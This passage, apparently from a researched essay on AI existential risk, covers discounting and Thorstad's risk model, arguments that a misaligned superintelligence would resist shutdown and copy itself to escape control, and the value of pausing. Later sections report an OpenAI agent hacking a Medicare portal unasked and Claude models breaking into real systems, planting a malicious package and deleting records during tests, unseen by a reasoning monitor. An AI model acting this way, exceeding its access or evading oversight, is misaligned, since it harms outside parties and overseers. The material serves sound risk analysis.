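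This is a disagreement about how to weigh lives, and the size of the future can't settle it. But people with these views may still care deeply about the long term. For them, the worst thing AI could do is help create a future containing an astronomical amount of suffering, which could be far worse than one with no people in it.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually count future benefits for less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses discount rates of 2% and 3% a year. In Bostrom's future, a billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years, so 10 million are born each year. If those births continue forever and are discounted at 3% a year, they are worth 10 million ÷ 0.03, or about 333 million lives today. The future would then be worth about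 4% as much as the people now alive, and the first step in Parfit's comparison would again be worse than the second, by a factor of about 19.

One argument for discounting the future is that money can be invested and grow, but lives don't earn interest. Another is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today would outweigh 2.6 million deaths five centuries from now. Many philosophers find pure time preference difficult to defend, and it is hard to see why someone's date of birth should matter more than their place of birth.

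A better reason for discounting the future is that humanity might go extinct first. This reason doesn't depend on preferring the present or on doubts about possible people. *The Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that at that constant risk, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. With 10 million births a year, the expected number of future lives is about 10 billion, a millionth of Bostrom's figure.

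### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most damaging objection to Bostrom's arithmetic, because he accepts all of Bostrom's premises about value. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that supporters of the arithmetic confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, neglect how populations actually change, and ignore background risk, which is the danger that remains after a particular catastrophe is averted. Preventing a catastrophe this century does not save a billion years of human life if something else is likely to cause extinction in the next.

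His *High risk, low reward* develops a model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v. In every century there is the same probability, r, that humanity goes extinct, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

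Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The probability of surviving this century goes up by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century, v, and then faces the same kind of future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The gain from the action is therefore

f × r × (v/r) = f × v

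Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's worth of value.

Suppose that in this model the risk is 20% a century, and a century contains a billion lives. Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point then cuts the risk by a fraction f of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is worth about 50 lives, compared with 100 million in his calculation.

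Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would restore the larger figure. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the square of its number, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950v when r is 0.2%, but only 4.5v when r is 20%. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century when r is 20%. He concludes that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, the reverse of what most people would expect.

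### A time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", after they acquire the technology to destroy themselves but before they learn to control it. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level. Cutting this century's risk now improves the chance of reaching a long, safe future. If V is the value of that future, the gain is

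f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

The first part is always worth less than a century, but the second can be very large, because a safe future with a risk of 0.01% per century is worth 9,999v. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% when the risk during the perils is 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
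|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the perils have to be short and the later risk has to be very low. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. When the perils are short, a higher risk also makes reducing it more valuable, as is usually assumed. If they last two centuries, raising r from 2% to 20% makes the same 10% cut about eight times as valuable.

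Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Growing wisdom might help, but he thinks the arguments for it don't explain such a large fall. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worry is new technology. Space colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligence that controlled Earth would probably not let "a few stubborn Martian colonists" stand in its way.

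Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every other risk. This is a large omission, because that possibility is one of the main reasons to expect the risk to fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks that persist, like that of nuclear war, from transition risks, which humanity faces once. Building superintelligence may be a transition risk: it might kill everyone, but if humanity survives, much of that danger may be over. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

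Even the lower figure makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 95% chance that it remains at 20% forever. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.05 × 160v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 8v, which is 80 times its value if the risk never falls. Thorstad's model is a sound correction to Bostrom's arithmetic, but the value of reducing risk stays as low as a fraction of a century's value only if one is almost certain that humanity will never become safe.

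### Small chances of enormous gains

Nearly all of that 8v comes from an outcome with a probability of 5%, but the same method also applies to much smaller probabilities. For example, someone might have to choose between certainly saving 99 million lives and a 1 in 100 million chance of saving 10¹⁶. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 100 million lives, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept such gambles however small the chance of success.

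One remedy is to put an upper limit on how valuable a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people living in freedom and peace. Hardly anyone would exchange a guarantee of this for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however much better that future was. A limit on value explains this reaction, but it also has the odd consequence that another trillion good lives add almost no value as the total approaches the limit.

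The charge of fanaticism is stronger against advice to individuals than against public policy. Many published estimates of existential risk from AI are one percent or higher, so a government that could cut the risk substantially would not be gambling on a tiny probability. An individual donor or researcher usually would be, because one person's contribution is very unlikely to decide the outcome. A single vote in a national election is also very unlikely to decide the outcome, yet many people consider voting worthwhile.

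### Surviving and flourishing

Maxipok also relies on the idea that avoiding catastrophe secures most of what matters. William MacAskill, a philosopher closely associated with concern for the long term, disputes this in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). He divides the problem into Surviving, the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, and Flourishing, the value of the future if we do avoid one, as a share of the best that is feasible. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as approximately the product of the two.

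Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The future then has an expected value of 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Making any surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

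These figures measure the potential gain without accounting for how hard it would be to achieve. MacAskill thinks work on Flourishing is probably less tractable, and he claims only that it belongs in "the same ballpark of priority". The figure of 10% is also controversial. If value has a fairly low upper limit, the common-sense utopia might be close to the best possible future, and Flourishing could be high in most worlds where people survive. MacAskill's low figure depends on the opposite assumption, that a future most people would call wonderful could still fall far short of what is feasible.

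*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a way to count both kinds of benefit. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if we do nothing and K₀ the average value of the future if we avoid it. If an action changes these to P₁ and K₁, its total effect is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. Only the first part counts under maxipok. For the authoritarian world government that prevents bioterrorism, with K₀ at 100, the first part is a gain of 1 and the second is a loss of 5.

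MacAskill's argument keeps all of Bostrom's premises about value, so it is no help to someone who rejects them. But it weakens the link between caring about the long term and focusing on existential risk. If a few countries or companies are about to decide who controls advanced AI and what values it has, influencing those decisions could matter as much as preventing extinction.

### What remains without possible people

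Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Shulman and Thornley argue that these deaths alone, without counting people who might never exist, justify much more spending on prevention under the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" estimates that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It assumes that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. For a US population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About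 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if only they were counted.

The weakest number here is the 0.1 points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley think the true figure is probably five times higher. They also see a political advantage in arguing this way, because the argument from future lives "overshoots" by justifying extreme sacrifices by living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* replies that making AI safety a very high priority probably does require some concern for future generations. This seems right, since a measure can be well worth its cost without being more important than everything else a government might do.

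Shulman and Thornley's conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's 97% threshold, even though both calculations leave out possible people. Shulman and Thornley consider safety research and pandemic monitoring, which need not delay any benefits of AI, while Bostrom considers what people would lose by waiting for those benefits. Concern for the living therefore strongly supports relatively cheap precautions, but gives much weaker support to a pause of several decades, during which most of today's adults would die.

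Other reasons to care about humanity's survival involve neither early deaths nor the interests of possible people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Nobody dies early, so a calculation that counted only years of life lost would show no harm. Scheffler thinks people would be horrified, and that many of their activities would come to seem pointless, because much of what people value in their own lives depends on the expectation that others will come after them. For example, a researcher might see little reason to begin work on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years.

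*High risk, low reward* mentions related arguments by other philosophers. Extinction would leave human projects forever unfinished and end every nation, culture and family, along with all art, science and music. Ord adds that we owe a debt to earlier generations, who built and protected the world they handed down to us, and that we can repay it only by passing that world on.

These reasons explain why someone who rejects Bostrom's arithmetic might still think that killing the last 80 million people would be much worse than killing any other 80 million. None of them grows in proportion to the number of future lives, so they can't show that the last step in Parfit's comparison is a million times worse than the first. Some of these reasons also apply when nobody dies. If AI systems took over science, art and government and people could no longer influence any of it, a researcher might lose the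 sense of contributing to a shared human project, even with many generations still to come.

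## What would make an AI catastrophe irreversible

A catastrophe destroys the long future only if nobody can undo it. Extinction is physically irreversible, because once the last human has died there is nobody left to repair anything. (A surviving AI system might conceivably re-create people from stored DNA, but no person could make it do so.)

Lock-in is irreversible in practice. It is physically possible to overthrow a worldwide tyranny or take power back from AI systems, but the people who want to do it lack the means. Lock-in can be more or less permanent. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is only 0.01%, it has about a 99% chance of lasting a century and about a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

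Other disasters can be reversed, but only by doing great harm. Suppose a harmful AI system spreads through the world's data centres, and governments remove it by shutting most of them down for a month. Hospitals, banks and power companies would struggle and some people would die, but people would be back in charge at the end. Such a shutdown does more damage as more of the economy comes to depend on AI, so governments that could accept one now might find it unthinkable a decade later.

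### Why a loss of control might be permanent

The usual argument that people could never regain control of a superintelligence has five steps. Most of them appear in *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

1. AI will not stop at human ability. There is no ceiling at the human level, and systems as general as people could soon help to build better ones.
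2. The most capable systems will pursue goals. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, which means finding ways around obstacles.
3. Those goals need not match ours. Developers train a system until it behaves well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training.
4. By the instrumental convergence thesis, such a system would have reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since with new goals it would no longer pursue the old ones.
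5. A superintelligence could succeed. It could copy itself onto other machines, plan further ahead than its operators, and outcompete people at earning money, doing research and running infrastructure.

A system that fitted all five steps would have both a reason and the ability to block correction, whereas an earthquake does nothing to hinder rebuilding. This is why people who accept the argument expect the loss to be permanent.

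Copying makes an AI system harder to shut down because people would have to find every copy. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, and each search is independent. With 100 copies, they have about a 37% chance of finding them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. These odds are probably too pessimistic for current systems. The most capable models need racks of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so few places could run a copy.

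The argument holds only if all five steps do. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance, which is still very high for a conclusion like this one.

### Which steps the critics reject

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whom Kasirzadeh cites, object to combining the claim that AI will outgrow human control with the claim that intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first claim requires general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second is plausible only if "intelligence" means skill at achieving any given goals. If so, the argument relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". Its defenders can reply that skill at achieving goals might be enough to overpower people, and that a system could reflect on its goals and keep them.

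The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly reject the last step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they deny that more capable systems must gain more power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that humans are powerful because of their tools and that AI is one of those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

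Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore control what a system can do rather than rely on it to have good goals. A company can give the system access only to what its task requires, monitor its actions, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They acknowledge that people will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, with less oversight. They expect the resulting errors to discourage this, which seems reasonable for errors that people notice in time.

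Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that dangerously wrong goals would go unnoticed. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system that deliberately behaved well until it had enough power would be harder to catch. They call such deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

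The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion especially matters here because a system that could talk people into giving it access would not need to get past any technical barrier.

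Other critics dispute how quickly AI would pass from human level to superintelligence. A commenter on *The Problem* thought that three years of working with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. Some people reject the whole argument. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher quoted in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), called such arguments "sci-fi" and suggested that AI companies find them useful for recruiting. He may be right about recruiting, but that wouldn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

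### A small group with obedient machines

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by misaligned AI. The argument for the first danger is quite different, because it could happen even if the AI followed every order.

Dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak secrets, workers can strike, and even a ruler whom nobody defies will eventually die. AI systems might do the work of the soldiers, officials and workers, and keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. Regimes commonly fall through disobedience or a ruler's death, so removing these threats could reduce a 2% yearly chance of collapse to something closer to 0.01%.

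The regime could still fall if its leaders quarrelled, its AI systems failed, or a foreign power invaded. A dictatorship in one country with strong rivals is therefore not locked in for the whole world. The danger is greatest if one group gets so far ahead in AI that no other country could resist it.

Making AI systems more obedient doesn't help against this danger and may make it worse. Systems that refuse illegal orders would be better protection, as would rules that require several independent people to approve important orders. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "inescapable" tension between precautions, because central control over AI might help to contain a superintelligence but also concentrates power, which they want to prevent.

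### Only one attempt

People usually make technology safer by trial and error. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study what happened and engineers change the next aircraft. Bostrom observes that our ways of coping with danger come from long experience with repeated disasters, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. Trial and error requires survivors who can try again, and an existential catastrophe leaves no survivors, or none able to repair the damage.

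Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that humanity has only one attempt at superintelligence, a claim central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to a critical review in Lawfare, they are worried about future systems that would be "smarter than humanity collectively", not about any existing system. They propose suspending all efforts to build thinking machines.

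In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) restates the argument using historical examples. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had foreseen that something might go wrong, so they made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The mistake cut off the radio link that engineers needed to correct it. An off switch or a monitoring program has the same weakness if the AI it is meant to control can disable it.

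Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. In 1940 Germany invaded through the Ardennes forest, which the French had expected to slow an army long enough for them to move troops into place. France could lose many small battles and learn from them, but it had only one attempt at the war as a whole. Similarly, developers can make many mistakes with individual AI systems and still have only one chance to avoid a mistake that ends their control.

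Testing weaker systems first may not solve this problem. Any experiment that humanity is sure to survive involves an AI too weak to defeat humanity, and an AI that reasons well may recognise this and behave well for that reason. Yudkowsky compares such testing to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by seeing what they do with ten dollars.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments before then. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal. Yudkowsky denies believing the second claim. He thinks experience and testing brought NASA's Mars Observer probe close to success, but not close enough. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993 after 330 days of flight, three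 days before it was due to enter orbit. Leaked fuel vapours had probably caused an explosion.

The disagreement is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will apply to stronger AI. Another commenter made this point and added that Yudkowsky's arguments could not establish how much. His examples can't either, since he chose projects that failed, and some first attempts succeed. Viking 1, for example, landed safely on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars. Yudkowsky answers that engineers understood the physics of spaceflight far better than anyone understands the thinking of current AI models. This argument is more persuasive than his examples, and it suggests that a much better understanding of how these models work would make the first attempt safer.

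### What waiting is worth

Suppose a developer has a system that pays 10 if it is safe and costs 1,000 if it is unsafe, with a 2% chance that it is unsafe. The expected result of deploying it now is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2

If the developer instead waits, at a cost of 1, it finds out whether the system is safe and deploys it only if it is. The expected result is then

0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8

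Now suppose that people could repair a failure for 20. Deploying immediately gives

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4

which is better than waiting. The chance of failure is still 2%, but failure no longer costs enough to justify the delay. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice whenever a failure would cost more than 50.

In practice, nobody knows for certain whether people could repair a failure. Let u be the chance that a failure would be irreparable, and suppose an irreparable failure means a loss of 1,000 and a repairable one a loss of 20. Deploying now is worth 9.4 − 19.6u, which falls below the value of waiting, 8.8, once u exceeds about 3%. Someone who is 95% sure that people could repair any failure should therefore still wait, as long as waiting loses this little value and provides this much information.

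LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues more generally for "radical optionality", meaning strong efforts to keep options open before AI transforms society. But waiting also delays benefits, including the medical ones that Bostrom emphasises in his work on when to launch superintelligence. If the losses from delay are large enough, waiting could be the worse choice.

The calculation also assumes that waiting always reveals whether the system is safe. Suppose instead that the developer runs a test that all safe systems pass but that catches only some unsafe ones. If the developer deploys any system that passes, the expected results are as follows.

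| Share of unsafe systems the test catches | Expected result of waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.8 |
| 90% | 6.8 |
| 56% | 0 |
| 50% | −1.2 |
| 0% | −11.2 |

Never deploying the system gives 0, so a test that catches fewer than 56% of unsafe systems is not worth using in this example. A system that recognises the test and behaves well until it ends would pass, so the test might be least reliable for the systems that matter most. Time is valuable only if people use it to learn something relevant.

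Rivals create a different problem. Suppose a rival with a similar system might deploy while the first developer waits. The rival would take the reward of 10, but an unsafe system would cost the first developer 1,000 whoever built it. If the rival is certain to deploy first, the expected result of waiting is

−0.02 × 1,000 − 1 = −21

This is worse than the −10.2 from deploying now, assuming deploying first would stop the rival from deploying. Waiting is still better if the chance of being overtaken is below about 64%.

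Rushing doesn't improve safety in this example, because the expected damage is 20 whichever company deploys. The first developer rushes only to win the reward and avoid the loss from waiting. If two developers both think this way, they may race to deploy even though the expected result is negative and both would do better if both waited. Each may also believe its own system is safer, which gives it another reason to go first.

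An enforceable agreement to wait would remove this pressure. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander favours working for a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the companies most concerned about alignment to pause together for as long as their lead over other companies allows, perhaps two months or six, to do alignment research. In the example, a lead is a period when the chance of being overtaken is close to zero. Alexander disagrees that careful companies must stop on their own even if the race continues without them, because this would sacrifice the backup plan while making a global pause little or no more likely.

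### The normal-technology reply

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most AI failures to be more like one that costs 20 than one that costs 1,000. They think AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Factories had to change their layouts and working practices before electricity greatly improved productivity, and the gains hardly showed in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road trials only as quickly as safety allowed.

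Slow adoption would give society some of the benefits of waiting without anyone having to order a pause. Organisations could learn from small failures before giving AI more important jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, the ability of a system to withstand and recover from harm. In the worked example, greater resilience would lower the harm a failure does from 1,000 towards 20.

They would object to the example's 2% chance of an unsafe system, since they think probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. The comparison is a good argument for doing more research before making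 an irreversible choice. But astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without affecting it, whereas some evidence about a superintelligence may be available only after someone has built one.

Slow adoption also gives less protection if a system causes harm before any customer uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 and later hacked other companies. People recovered from these incidents, which supports the expectation that failures will be repairable, but slow adoption by hospitals or factories would not have prevented them.

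### Where the two sides stood in late 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, MIRI, still considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and points to widespread calls for an international agreement to prohibit building it (MIRI, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose restricting access to AI as the main defence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that such restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. They concede that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default". Their proposals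 are well suited to defending against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, but it is less clear that they would work against a superintelligence that could get around each new defence.

Defenders of the normal-technology view have also become clearer about what could prove them wrong. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the view "unless and until" there is a sudden break in progress, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new organisation whose work will include testing for this. In the team's first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, and the team concluded that the agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

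METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That is evidence for the opposite view, although a single doubling is not the sudden break that Narayanan describes. If progress kept accelerating, developers might build a superintelligence while hospitals and factories were still learning to use much weaker systems. Slow adoption would then give people little useful experience before the attempt that mattered most.

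## How existential risk differs from sectoral AI harms

A harm can be irreversible for its victims and still leave everyone else able to respond. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour and the patient dies, the hospital can still withdraw the program, the family can sue, and later patients may be safer. Calling a harm "recoverable" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies who can recover.

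Kasirzadeh observes that writers usually distinguish existential risks from social risks (such as discrimination, surveillance and leaked personal data) by how far the harm spreads and whether people can recover from it. These two criteria roughly match scope and intensity in Bostrom's grid. The table adds four more questions, which matter more for preventing harm.

| Question | Sectoral AI harm | Existential catastrophe |
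|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | People within reach of one kind of system, such as claimants, patients or job applicants | Everyone alive, and the people who would have lived later |
| How badly? | Anything from a wasted afternoon to death | Death, or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have held |
| Is recovery possible? | Sometimes not for the victims, but nearly always for the society around them | Not for humanity as a whole |
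| Can society learn from repeated cases? | Yes, because similar failures keep happening | Only from smaller failures beforehand |
| Can victims hold anyone liable or get compensation? | Often, though it may take years | No. Either nobody is left to claim, or nobody has the power to enforce a claim |
| What evidence exists? | Case files, audits, complaints and statistics | Theory, experiments, forecasts and much smaller incidents |

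Some dangers are neither sectoral nor existential. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a month would cause harm far beyond one sector, but humanity would survive and could rebuild.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their childcare benefits and told them to repay the money in full, sometimes because of a tiny mistake. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) adds that marriages broke up and people lost their houses.

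In the child benefit scandal, an algorithm that the tax office introduced to find cheats led to false accusations, but people insisted on full repayment and kept pursuing families who could not pay. A parliamentary inquiry called those responsible "blind to people, blind to justice". NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) oversimplifies by attributing the scandal to the algorithm. Sectoral harms often involve both bad software and bad administration, so fixing the software may not be enough.

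The state has since tried to repair the damage. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the recovery operation. Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400, for a total of roughly €1.8 billion. Compensation includes €500 for distress for every six months that the trouble lasted. Separate schemes cover children, former partners and bereaved relatives. The government had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of debts and arrears by early 2024. For parents whose children went into care, the Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) announced free legal aid and help from a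 support team.

Compensation cannot restore the years that children spent away from home, so for some of these families the harm is permanent. But the Netherlands kept its courts, newspapers and parliament, and through them people exposed the scandal, investigated it and made the government pay. The country could recover, and the scandal barely affected humanity's prospects. A person who loses a child to a faulty accusation may still be as badly off as one who loses a child in a worldwide disaster.

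Compensation has also gone wrong. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which relied on internal emails and seven people close to the operation. The investigation found that at least 20,000 parents who were not victims had received €30,000 or more. If that is correct, nearly half of those recognised as victims were not, and the mistake cost at least €600 million. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter the Dutch Ministry of Finance sent to parliament that July, the responsible minister accepted that members were right to ask about overcompensation. The number of people harmed is therefore still disputed, even with complete files and years of review. But investigators can recount from the files, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has not happened.

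### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Unlike the tax office's algorithm, which scored people and left officials to act on the results, an AI agent takes actions itself. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these events using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

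The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or set up a way to return. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, which have since become public. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the information "not particularly sensitive". Marles was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

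Nobody stopped the breach either. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, after going back over billions of agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for a day and a half. The breach stayed small because the agent needed only some spending figures for its task and the portal held nothing more valuable, with little help from Australia's defences.

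Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct implications as minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the government had good procedures for malicious hacking, but that these were not designed for a novel incident of this kind. It judged the breach important mainly for what it revealed about how prepared Australia was.

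### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic published a much more detailed assessment of its own models in September 2026. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during "capture the flag" cybersecurity tests, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

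The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. After getting online, the model tried to register an email address, which required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy one. When it couldn't get a number, it switched to a free email service. It then opened an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

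Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, broke into several accounts, and stopped when it realised its mistake. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

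In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later tested that explanation by rerunning the model from particular points in the records with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not much change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing.

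The company also tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer models did so about 30% of the time. An AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. These are the company's findings about its own products, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation with access to the records and staff.

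### How the International AI Safety Report classifies the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how they arise, not into sectoral and existential risks. The report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

- Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
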